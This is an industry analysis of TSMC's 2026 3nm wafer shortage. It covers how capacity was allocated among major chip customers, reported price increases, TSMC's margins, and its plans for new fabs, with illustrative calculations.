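Intel buys 3nm chips from TSMC, but it is also a manufacturer with shortages of its own. In January, Intel said in its *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* that supply constraints had "meaningfully limited" its ability to meet demand. This statement does not by itself show that TSMC had cut Intel's allocation.

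The tightest constraint was in Intel's own factories and did not involve 3nm wafers. TrendForce reported in late 2025 that chief financial officer David Zinsner had singled out Intel 10 and Intel 7, two older processes that Intel did not plan to expand. Zinsner said Intel was steering customers towards other products and expected the shortage to peak in the first quarter of 2026.

By July, Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) described an industry-wide shortage of leading-edge wafers, memory and the substrates that chips sit on. The shortage could include wafers Intel buys from TSMC, but the comments don't mention any cut. Intel also needed TSMC less than before, because its newer PC processors use its own 18A process, which competes with TSMC's most advanced nodes. Output of 18A rose by more than 50% in a single quarter. No other large 3nm customer could move its processors into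 its own factories. Intel had planned its move years earlier as part of rebuilding its manufacturing business, so it wasn't responding to TSMC's allocation in 2026.

### Broadcom, Google and Amazon

Google's supply is hard to observe because Broadcom and MediaTek help design its TPUs and arrange their production. Broadcom's statements to investors are the closest public evidence of TPU supply.

In March, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that the company had secured leading-edge wafers, high-bandwidth memory and substrates for 2026 to 2028, as TrendForce noted. Later that month its marketing director, Ramachandran, complained of the bottleneck at TSMC. Both statements can be true, because Broadcom could have secured enough wafers for the orders it expected but not for orders that came later. In that case, The Information's report that TSMC couldn't give Broadcom all it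 wanted would be about wafers for the later orders.

Tan's statement matters to the dispute over loyalty because a newcomer can benefit from an old customer's bookings. OpenAI had never made a chip before it designed its first custom accelerator with Broadcom, and it could draw on Broadcom's capacity, packaging and experience with TSMC. A rule favouring long-term customers would therefore also help some very new chip projects.

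Broadcom's customers were ordering far ahead. In June, Broadcom said Meta had ordered enough custom chips and network equipment to fill a gigawatt of data centres, with deliveries to start in the second half of 2027 (MarketBeat, *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). That is at least a year after the order, and making and packaging the chips normally takes about half that time. Meta may have been reserving a place in the queue, or its buildings may not be ready sooner.

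Apart from Nvidia and Apple, Amazon is the customer most clearly reported to have gained capacity. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors early in the year that he expected customers to commit to nearly all of the Trainium3 supply by mid-2026. Amazon therefore had good reason to ask for more wafers, and Chen's September report suggests it got some.

That report's explanation may be incomplete, because a tape-out needs very few wafers. Extra tape-outs would justify a large allocation only once the chips entered volume production, months later. Chen's sources may have meant that TSMC was reserving capacity for Amazon's next products, or that new versions of Trainium3 were already close to production.

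Chen also reported that TSMC was adjusting its allocation because large customers had changed their orders and because arrangements for making and packaging wafers had changed. Bookings from two years before therefore didn't fully determine who got wafers. TSMC reallocated some during the year, and a customer with a finished design and access to packaging was in a good position to take them. Amazon's adoption of Intel's EMIB packaging may have helped by sparing it part of the wait for CoWoS, though that is a guess.

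The headline of Chen's article also names MediaTek and Google's TPU among those shifting capacity. Such a shift might not change Google's total supply. If Google moved part of its TPU work from Broadcom to MediaTek, the wafers for that work would pass from one TSMC customer to another.

### Phone chips move to 2nm and cost more

Qualcomm and MediaTek were still getting 3nm chips in 2026. In July, TechNews' *AI 晶片應用擴大，台積電 3 奈米版圖再延伸* (2026), an article on the widening uses of TSMC's 3nm node, noted that Samsung's new folding phones would use Qualcomm's flagship 3nm processor. The reported April cuts to the two companies' allocations were their own decision.

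Both companies were also moving their flagship chips to 2nm. MediaTek announced in September 2025 that it had finished designing its first 2nm chip and would start volume production in late 2026. It must have chosen 2nm by about 2024, when phone makers were still the main users of 3nm and there was no shortage. Liu's explanation that phone-chip makers mainly wanted to escape the crowded 3nm node therefore can't be quite right for the decision to move. The shortage could more plausibly have affected how many 2nm wafers the companies ordered and how quickly they moved their other chips.

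Moving to 2nm is expensive, as the trade press has put a 2nm wafer at around US$30,000, compared with about US$20,000 for 3nm. If both hold 640 phone-sized dies, the cost per die before defects rises from US$31 to US$47. A denser process can recover some of that by making the die smaller, but designers usually use the saved area for new features. The customer also pays for a new design and new masks. The move brought only temporary relief from the shortage, since by July Liu was reporting that cloud companies' AI chips were tightening 2nm supply as well.

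This was unwelcome for customers that TSMC had steered to 2nm in January. They had given up 3nm, where they knew the queue, just as a new queue was forming for 2nm. They were at least early, and TechNode reported that Qualcomm and MediaTek were already among the major 2nm customers.

Qualcomm also raised its prices. In July it told customers that chip prices would go up by a double-digit percentage from 1 September, to pass on higher costs from its suppliers, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged TSMC* (2026). The increase does not get Qualcomm any more wafers, and phone makers already facing expensive memory could respond by buying fewer chips or turning to MediaTek.

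TSMC's 3nm prices alone probably can't account for a rise of that size. A 15% increase in wafer prices, the largest reported for the second half of 2026, would add about US$5 to the cost of the silicon in each phone processor, before accounting for defective chips. If Qualcomm charged an illustrative US$200 for the processor, a 10% rise would add US$20, four times as much. Packaging, 2nm wafers and chips from older nodes may explain the rest. Qualcomm may also have found that it could charge more while supply was tight.

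### Samsung and Intel as alternatives

TechInsights wrote in February that the 3nm shortage was forcing some major customers to consider Samsung and Intel. But the companies with firm plans to use foundries besides TSMC often had other reasons.

Tesla's contract is the best documented. Samsung disclosed in July 2025 that it had signed a US$16.5 billion chipmaking deal running to 2033. Elon Musk identified the customer as Tesla and the chip as AI6, to be made in Texas. Tesla signed months before the 2026 shortage became acute. Musk said Samsung would let Tesla help improve the factory's efficiency and that the site was close to his home. Samsung had a new factory to fill, so it probably also had reason to offer a good price.

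Tesla also stayed with TSMC. In July 2026 Musk named both TSMC and Samsung as partners for Tesla's Optimus robots, DIGITIMES reported. Tesla's AI5 chip, which both foundries are to make, should reach volume production in mid-2027 and go first into Optimus, according to TechNews, so TSMC had little AI5 production to cut in 2026. Splitting production between the two foundries gives Tesla some protection against a shortage in 2027 but requires extra design work.

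Intel made very little for outside customers in 2026. Its foundry business had revenue of US$5.8 billion in the second quarter, but only US$293 million, or 5%, came from other companies. TSMC's revenue that quarter was more than 130 times Intel's foundry revenue from outside customers.

Intel also couldn't have quickly supplied a company that had just failed to get 3nm wafers. It had only begun risk production, an early stage before a process is proven, on 18A-P, the version of 18A it hopes to sell to others. For the next process, 14A, it planned to finish a nearly final design kit in October 2026 and reach high volume in 2028. In July, Intel described growing interest in 14A but named no outside customer that had committed to it. An outside customer might also have to compete for factory space with Intel's own processors, because Intel couldn't make enough of them.

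Packaging was Intel's more practical offer. The company reported a growing backlog for EMIB-T, its packaging method for large AI chips, with high-volume production due in 2027. A customer with an existing 3nm design would still need TSMC's wafers.

The timing of any future Intel contract will be weak evidence of the customer's motive, because politics could also play a part. The US government has owned about a tenth of Intel since August 2025, and it has pressed American companies to have more chips made at home. A company might place an order with Intel to please Washington, or to avoid depending on Taiwan, even if TSMC had offered it every wafer it wanted.

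### Who was refused, cut or delayed

DigiTimes's March story, as Wccftech and TechNode retold it, exaggerated how hard it was for large customers outside a favoured group to get 3nm wafers. These customers' experiences differed, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

| What happened | Who | Who says so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC turned down new 3nm work | companies that nobody has named | unnamed chipmakers and design houses |
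| TSMC supplied less than the customer wanted | Broadcom | unnamed sources; Broadcom confirmed a general bottleneck |
| The customer cut its own orders | Qualcomm and MediaTek, for phone chips | unnamed sources |
| The customer got more 3nm capacity | Amazon | unnamed supply chain sources |
| The customer increased its supply, on several nodes | AMD | AMD |
| The customer shifted work to its own factories | Intel | Intel |

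Delays caused by 3nm supply are the hardest to document. AMD kept to its schedule, and Meta's long wait for its Broadcom chips may be unrelated to wafer supply. A company could also easily hide a delay by announcing a product later without mentioning its original target date.

In a looser sense, nobody could secure enough. In early December, Wei opened the groundbreaking ceremony for TSMC's fifth Arizona fab by telling customers that he had no more chips to offer, as 東森美洲電視's *台積電鳳凰城P5動土！魏哲家：AI旺產能真的不夠* (2026) reported. He joked that they should ask the makers of chip equipment instead, according to 三立新聞網's *沒多餘晶圓了！魏哲家點名3大設備商高層「台積電晶圓不夠去找他們要」* (2026). The guests included the heads of AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm, a vice-president of AWS, and Tim Cook of Apple. If Wei meant at all literally that he had no more chips, Apple, which had supposedly kept first place for a decade, got the same answer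 as the other customers.

The March claim is most believable for the smaller designers, but also hardest to check. According to TechNode's summary, firms that design chips on contract declined orders for lack of 3nm wafers. Such a firm usually earns a fee for the design and then a margin on every chip, so if it declines a project it loses both, and perhaps the client's next chip as well. Accepting the project and failing to deliver could cost more. Neither retelling names a firm that declined work, so there is no case to examine.

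Some newcomers avoided the 3nm shortage by using older processes. Taalas, a start-up whose chips run AI models very quickly, built its first product on TSMC's 6nm process, though it may have chosen that process more for cost than for capacity. In November 2026 AMD announced that it was buying Taalas, which would let the start-up's future chips benefit from AMD's standing as a TSMC customer.

### Whether the shortage protects Nvidia

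A shortage can protect a market leader even if the foundry treats all its customers fairly. Suppose TSMC can make 100 wafers of AI accelerators, of which Nvidia has booked 60 and its rivals 40. Cloud companies then come to prefer the rivals' chips and want 60 wafers' worth, but the rivals can still deliver only 40. The cloud companies need the computing power, so they buy Nvidia's chips too, and Nvidia keeps 60% of the market without cutting its prices.

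But the capacity limit protects whatever share each company has booked, not just Nvidia's. If customers wanted more Nvidia chips, the limit would protect AMD and Google. It held Nvidia back at least part of the time, since The Information named Nvidia and Broadcom as companies that couldn't get all they asked for.

AMD's data centre revenue rose 47%, from US$5.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to US$8.5 billion in the third, while TSMC's HPC revenue grew by about 45%. AMD therefore grew about as fast as the supply of HPC chips, as one would expect if the shortage were keeping each customer's share of supply steady. The comparison is crude because AMD's revenue includes memory and other parts that TSMC doesn't make, TSMC's HPC category includes PC chips, and AMD sells a chip some time after TSMC has sold the wafer.

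For the fourth quarter, however, Dina (2026), in *AMD earnings*, reported that AMD forecast revenue of US$17 billion, which would put it ahead of Intel for the first time. That is 28% more than in the third quarter, while TSMC forecast growth of 15%. AMD's growth would come largely from the MI455X and the racks built around it. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle were already running the first of these racks. All five could also buy from Nvidia, so the shortage evidently didn't keep AMD, a serious rival, from reaching Nvidia's best customers.

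It may still have slowed that rival down. In the spring, Su said that the main customers for AMD's new accelerators were forecasting more demand than AMD had planned for. If wafers had been freely available, AMD might have sold more in 2026, as might Google or Amazon. A start-up without bookings or a large partner would have lost the most, because it can't win customers if it can't get its chips made.

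A more serious worry is that Nvidia could book extra capacity to keep it from competitors. If demand were weak, unsold chips would reveal this. But in 2026 Nvidia could sell nearly everything TSMC made for it, so a booking meant to block AMD would look the same as one meant to serve Nvidia's own customers.

China's market regulator said in September 2025 that it had preliminarily found that Nvidia broke the country's antitrust law over its purchase of the networking company Mellanox. That case concerns the conditions China attached to the purchase, not how TSMC divided its wafers. A regulator that investigated the wafer allocation could demand the records that outsiders lack.

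## Why TSMC did not end the queue by charging more or building sooner

TSMC had to choose among its customers only because it priced 3nm wafers below the level at which orders would have matched output. At a high enough price, some customers would have dropped out and the others could have bought every wafer they wanted. TSMC did raise prices in 2026, but probably by much less than was needed to end the shortage. It also decided to build more 3nm fabs, but too late to add capacity that year.

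### How a low price creates a queue

Suppose a foundry can make 100 wafers and charges US$20,000 for each. Five customers want wafers, and each has a maximum price it would pay. The figures are invented.

| Customer's product | Wafers wanted | Highest price per wafer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI accelerator | 40 | US$60,000 |
| Server processor | 30 | US$40,000 |
| Flagship phone chip | 30 | US$28,000 |
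| PC processor | 30 | US$24,000 |
| Cheaper phone chip | 20 | US$21,000 |

At US$20,000 per wafer, all five customers place orders, for 150 wafers in total, but the foundry can make only 100. Because all five are willing to pay that price, the foundry has to choose among them some other way, such as by past purchases or booking date. If it raises the price by 10%, only the maker of cheaper phone chips leaves, and orders still exceed output by 30 wafers. At US$25,000 the PC company leaves too, and the queue is gone. The foundry then earns US$2.5 million from its 100 wafers instead of US$2.0 million.

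If demand was 40% above supply, the middle of the range that analysts were assuming in July, and orders fall by roughly *e* per cent for each 1% rise in price, the real price would have had to be multiplied by 1.4^(1/*e*) to bring demand down to supply. That is a 40% rise if *e* is 1, nearly a doubling if *e* is 0.5, and nearly a quadrupling if *e* is 0.25.

For AI chips, *e* is probably low because the wafer is a small part of what the buyer pays. With 29 good dies per wafer, as in the earlier example, the two compute dies in a Rubin GPU cost about US$1,400. Doubling the wafer price would add another US$1,400, or 3% to 4% of the price of an accelerator that sold for, say, US$40,000. It would add about US$34 to the cost of a phone processor, or 17% of an illustrative US$200 price. Phone and PC companies would therefore leave the queue first, as they do in the example.

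A price high enough to end the queue would therefore have favored AI customers more strongly than anything the design houses described. TSMC charged less, which kept 3nm affordable for phone companies, but it still had to decide how many wafers they got.

### Reported price rises

The reports of price increases rely on unnamed sources. In late May, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026) relayed a Commercial Times story about 3nm. A month later, Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reported that the increases went well beyond 3nm. Wccftech's *TSMC Follows Samsung and SK Hynix Into Price Surge* gives the size of those increases, based on Culpium's reporting. In July, Nikkei Asia reported the 2027 prices. Reuters' *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027* covers the basic increase, and Shilov's *TSMC eyes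 price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (2026) describes a surcharge on top of it.

| Original report | Increase | What it applies to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial Times, May | up to 15% | 3nm, second half of 2026 |
| Culpium, June | 5% to 10% | 7nm and every newer node, already under way |
| Nikkei Asia, July | 5% to 10% | 2027 base prices |
| Nikkei Asia, July | a further 10% to 15% | HPC wafers beyond a customer's original volume, 2027 |

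The May and June reports differ on the size of the 2026 price increase. Both could be right, since Uko notes in *TSMC is reportedly hiking prices for 'all advanced nodes'* (2026) that the rises varied by customer, node and product.

If a customer paid the maximum increase each time, a US$20,000 wafer would cost US$23,000 in late 2026 and US$25,300 in 2027. An extra HPC wafer in 2027 would cost about US$28,750, or 44% more than the original price, which might lead some customers to reconsider their orders. The 2026 increase alone would have done little to reduce the queue. With *e* at 0.5, a 15% rise cuts excess demand from 40% of supply to about 31%.

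The surcharge matters most for allocation. According to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Declines To Confirm Report of 2027 Price Hikes*, it applies to capacity beyond a customer's initial forecast. A customer keeps the base price on its original volume and pays more for additions, so price starts to help decide who gets the extra wafers, where TSMC's managers have the most discretion. But a customer that expects to want more later could avoid the surcharge by inflating its initial forecast, unless TSMC makes it pay for wafers it doesn't take.

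Because its prices vary by customer, TSMC can also reward an old customer with a smaller increase. It could cut everyone's order by the same percentage and still raise one company's prices by 5% and another's by 10%. Wei's denial of favouritism in April was about capacity, and nobody has published which customers got the smaller increases. Apple doesn't seem to have been spared. In its account of Nikkei's July report, TrendForce names Apple as possibly one of the hardest hit.

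### What happened to TSMC's margins

TSMC usually describes its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic", as chief financial officer Wendell Huang did on the January call and a spokesperson did to Reuters in July. Between those statements, its executives were more candid. *TSMC does not rule out price rises* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Wei told shareholders in June he would "like" to raise prices. Huang told BBC News (2026) that inflation was raising costs, but ruled out sudden "fourfold, fivefold" increases.

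TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose by more than eight percentage points in three quarters, then slipped.

| Quarter | Gross margin | TSMC's main explanation for the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2025 | 59.5% | – |
| Q4 2025 | 62.3% | lower costs, exchange rate, fuller factories |
| Q1 2026 | 66.2% | lower costs, fuller factories, exchange rate |
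| Q2 2026 | 67.7% | lower costs, fuller factories |
| Q3 2026 | 66.4% | start-up costs of 2nm |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | 65–67% | start-up costs of 2nm, overseas fabs |

These explanations don't include higher prices, and the figures don show whether they should. In the third quarter, 3nm brought in about 28% of total revenue. If every 3nm customer had paid 15% more than before, with costs unchanged, the company's margin would have been about 1.3 points higher. TSMC had expected 2nm to lower the margin by three or four points in the second half, which is more than enough to hide that gain.

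### Reasons to hold prices down

On TSMC's April call, Wei said customers are partners who have to succeed in their own markets, so the company doesn't change prices dramatically. In July he added he didn't want to squeeze them out.

TSMC's restraint on price may be self-interested. It could overcharge customers once while their finished designs tie them to it, but every customer choosing a foundry for its next chip would notice. Suppose a customer spends US$1 billion a year and TSMC doubles its price. TSMC gains US$1 billion in the first year. If the customer then moves its next generation to Samsung or Intel, TSMC loses about US$660 million of gross profit a year, at a 66% margin, and is worse off within two years. But that assumes the lost customer's wafers would go unsold, and while the queue lasts, other customers will buy them. Restraint therefore pays off only when the shortage ends,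 which could be years away.

Higher prices also help competitors. *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room* (Li, 2026) reported that the planned increases had started a discussion about whether Intel and others could charge more. Intel would then have more money to spend on catching up. But a queue also drives customers to competitors. A company that can't get wafers at US$20,000 has a stronger reason to try Samsung than one that can get them at US$25,000.

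Politics may also have kept TSMC from charging more, although Wei and Huang didn't mention it when they explained their pricing. TSMC had 70.4% of the global foundry market at the end of 2025, according to TrendForce. Its biggest customers are American, it needs American permits for its Arizona fabs, and the US government owns part of Intel. Doubling prices during an AI boom would have given Washington a good excuse to intervene.

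### Whether TSMC charges too little

Several analysts thought TSMC could charge more. In April, Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked whether its profitability fully reflected its value. Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan argued in July that leading-edge foundries should earn more than memory makers in the long run, because they have fewer competitors.

The best evidence for this view is that 3nm earned a lower margin than TSMC's average in the first half of 2026, even though customers were queuing for it. TSMC expected 3nm's margin to pass the company average only in the second half. Much of the gap arose because TSMC was still writing off the cost of new machines. Even so, Nvidia was earning a gross margin above 70% on chips that it could not have made without TSMC.

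Memory makers did charge more. Prices of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, rose by about 90% in one quarter in early 2026, the Star-Telegram reported. Wei said in July that he was "really jealous" of one memory company's 86% margin. Raising prices is easier for memory makers because memory is largely standardised. Buyers expect its price to swing, and they switch suppliers when it does. The higher prices reduced demand, with some phone makers cutting their sales targets.

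TSMC may also already be using its pricing power quite fully. Its margin was more than ten points above its long-term target of "56% and higher". The reported 2027 price increases also cover older processes such as 28nm, by up to 10%. Yet Wei had said days earlier that demand for older processes was "not that strong" outside a few areas such as power-management chips and image sensors, so TSMC doesn't need higher prices to shorten a queue there. Rising costs could explain those increases, and Nikkei's sources cited materials, equipment and overseas plants. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* makes a similar point about the cost of new fabs. But a company can pass on its costs this easily only if its customers have few alternatives.

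TSMC seems to have charged less for 3nm than AI companies would have paid in 2026, though it still did very well overall. Whether that was a mistake depends on how many of those companies are still customers in 2030.

Low prices also made it harder for TSMC to tell how much capacity its customers needed. A customer that agrees to pay double for a wafer shows that it needs the wafer. Instead, TSMC had to guess how much capacity to build based on forecasts that customers could inflate at little expense.

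### The dispute over building

The technology analyst Benedict Evans criticised TSMC for being "unwilling/unable to expand capacity fast enough" to meet Nvidia's orders. He also cited Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said in 2024 that investing too little in AI was riskier than investing too much.

Tim Culpan quotes this criticism in the January Culpium article and calls it wrong and unfair because Google and Nvidia don't run the same risk as TSMC. He compares the companies' 2024 accounts, including depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads the cost of buildings and machines over their working lives.

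| 2024 | TSMC | Alphabet (Google) | Nvidia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital spending as a share of revenue | over 33% | 15% | 2.5% |
| Depreciation as a share of cost of revenue | 45% | 10% | 5.7% |

If demand falls, Nvidia can order fewer wafers. TSMC still has the fabs.

The depreciation figures make the difference look larger than it is. TSMC and Alphabet had similar gross margins in 2024 (TSMC's was around 56%). Suppose revenue fell by 30% at both, depreciation stayed the same and all other production costs fell in proportion. TSMC's gross margin would drop to about 48% and Alphabet's to about 54%. TSMC would be hurt more, but it would still be very profitable. This estimate somewhat understates TSMC's drop, because wages and some other factory costs wouldn't fall by 30% either.

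Whether a new fab is worth building depends on how much of its capacity TSMC expects to use. Suppose, again for illustration, that new capacity costs US$8,000 in depreciation for every wafer it can make, running costs are US$4,000 per wafer and each wafer sells for US$20,000. TSMC then earns US$8,000 on each wafer it sells and loses US$8,000 for each wafer of unused capacity, so the fab is worth building if TSMC expects to use more than half of its capacity over its life. Customers that pay nothing in advance don't bear the loss from unused capacity, so they will want TSMC to build even when the fab is unlikely to reach that level.

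If customers prepay a deposit of US$4,000 per wafer and forfeit it if they don't order, TSMC loses half as much on each idle wafer and needs to fill only a third of the fab. Any customer, old or new, that shares the risk this way has a good claim to the wafers.

When Hariharan asked about an AI bubble in January, Wei said he was "very nervous" because TSMC was about to invest US$52–56 billion. He had spent three or four months asking cloud companies whether their demand was real. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked their finances and found them "very rich". He went ahead with the record spending, though he said he didn't know whether the industry could have three, four or five good years in a row.

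Later events supported Evans. TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 revenue growth three times. In January it also raised its forecast of AI accelerator growth through 2029, from the mid-40s to the mid-to-high 50s per cent a year, and by July Wei would say only that the figure was higher still. A careful forecaster should sometimes guess too high, but TSMC guessed too low every time, and Wei conceded in January that "we used to be conservative".

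By January 2026, TSMC could do little to increase that year's supply. It had largely determined that supply in 2023 and 2024, when it kept capital spending flat at about US$30 billion a year while AI companies' orders were growing rapidly. Spending rose to US$40.9 billion in 2025. Culpan is right that TSMC carries the risk, which justifies caution but doesn't show that US$30 billion was the right amount.

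TSMC could also have put up more buildings in 2023 and 2024 and bought the equipment only when orders came. Cleanroom space was the main physical limit on 3nm in 2026, while equipment is the largest cost of a fab. Empty cleanrooms cost money too, and suitable land in Taiwan is scarce, but if the orders had not come, TSMC would have lost much less than on fully equipped fabs. On the April call, Hariharan asked whether TSMC would now build more cleanroom space as a strategy, and Wei said it was speeding up both construction and equipment purchases.

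### The new 3nm fabs

In April, TSMC announced plans for three more 3nm fabs, and in October it added a fourth. The starting dates below are TSMC's, with the October changes taken from 张's transcript. The last two columns are estimates based on the earlier figures of about five months to make and package an AI chip and one to two years to bring a fab to full output.

| Fab | Volume production starts | First finished AI chips | Full output |
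| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tainan, announced in April | first half of 2027 | mid to late 2027 | 2028–29 |
| Arizona, second fab | third quarter of 2027 | around the end of 2027 | 2028–29 |
| Tainan, announced in October | first half of 2028 | mid to late 2028 | 2029–30 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 2028 | mid-2028 to mid-2029 | 2029–30 |

TSMC needs two to three years to build a fab, but some of these dates are sooner because it had already started building. The Arizona building was finished, and construction in Japan had begun before TSMC decided what the fab would make. The first Tainan fab could hardly start production about a year after its announcement unless work there was also well under way.

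The four fabs will probably do little to ease allocation before 2028, but converting older machines helped sooner. According to the Commercial Times, 3nm capacity was about 130,000 wafers a month in early 2026, so the range reported for the second quarter was a rise of 23% to 35%. That is plausible, because TSMC's 3nm revenue grew by about a third from the first quarter to the second.

Newer nodes may also ease the shortage before the new fabs do. TSMC expects to more than double its yearly 2nm capacity in 2027, and every phone chip that moves to 2nm frees 3nm wafers. But AI companies also want 2nm, so they might take much of the new capacity and slow that move.

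Well before the fabs open, they could matter to designers starting a new chip in 2026, because TSMC can now promise wafers for 2028 and later that it couldn't have promised in January.

### Capital spending and Terafab

TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from US$52–56 billion to US$60–64 billion in July and kept it there in October. Wei gave rising demand as the main reason, but also said that TSMC was paying inflated prices for its tools, so not all of the increase will add capacity. TSMC spent US$40.6 billion in the first nine months and would have to spend at least US$19 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the new range, compared with US$15.7 billion in its biggest quarter of the year so far.

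Analysts expect the budget to keep growing. 张 cites 2027 forecasts of US$85 billion from Goldman Sachs and US$90 billion from UBS, while the average in a Bloomberg survey was US$75 billion. Much of the money will go to newer nodes. For example, the additional US$100 billion that TSMC promised Arizona in July is for 2nm and later processes and for packaging.

Musk's Terafab could add capacity that TSMC doesn't pay for alone. In April Wei treated the project as competition, but by October he was discussing with Musk's side whether TSMC could use the planned fab's capacity. Asked who would own and run the fab, he said various arrangements were possible but TSMC would have to operate it. TSMC was also looking at sites in Texas.

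If Musk's companies paid for the building and machines, they would bear much of the loss that Culpan worries about. They would also expect to be served first, and TSMC would find it harder to say that it has no favourites. But Wei described only talks, and a fab begun in 2027 would reach volume production around 2029 or 2030 at the earliest on TSMC's usual schedule, too late for anyone waiting for 3nm wafers in 2026.

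### What could leave the new fabs idle

AI demand could fall before the new fabs reach full output. If the dip that Wei thought possible came in 2028, two of the fabs would be at or near full output and the other two would be just starting. Deliveries could also stall despite high demand if customers lack the memory, packaging or electricity to use the chips.

Customers may also move to newer nodes. The fabs that open in 2028 will probably reach full output in 2029 or 2030. By then Nvidia is likely to be using A16 for its main accelerators, and A14 will have been in production for a year or more. This is why TSMC previously didn't add capacity to a node that had reached its target. It is now betting that enough products will stay on 3nm, such as network chips, server processors, car chips and cheaper accelerators.

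TSMC can limit the damage in either case. It can delay installing machines in Japan or in the second Tainan fab, and it already moves work among its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines. The risk is smaller for machines it installed early. Haas Liu of Bank of America noted in April that some of the 3nm equipment would be fully depreciated by 2027. After that, those lines can make money at much lower prices, so in a slump it would cost TSMC more to leave the newest 3nm fabs empty than the older ones.
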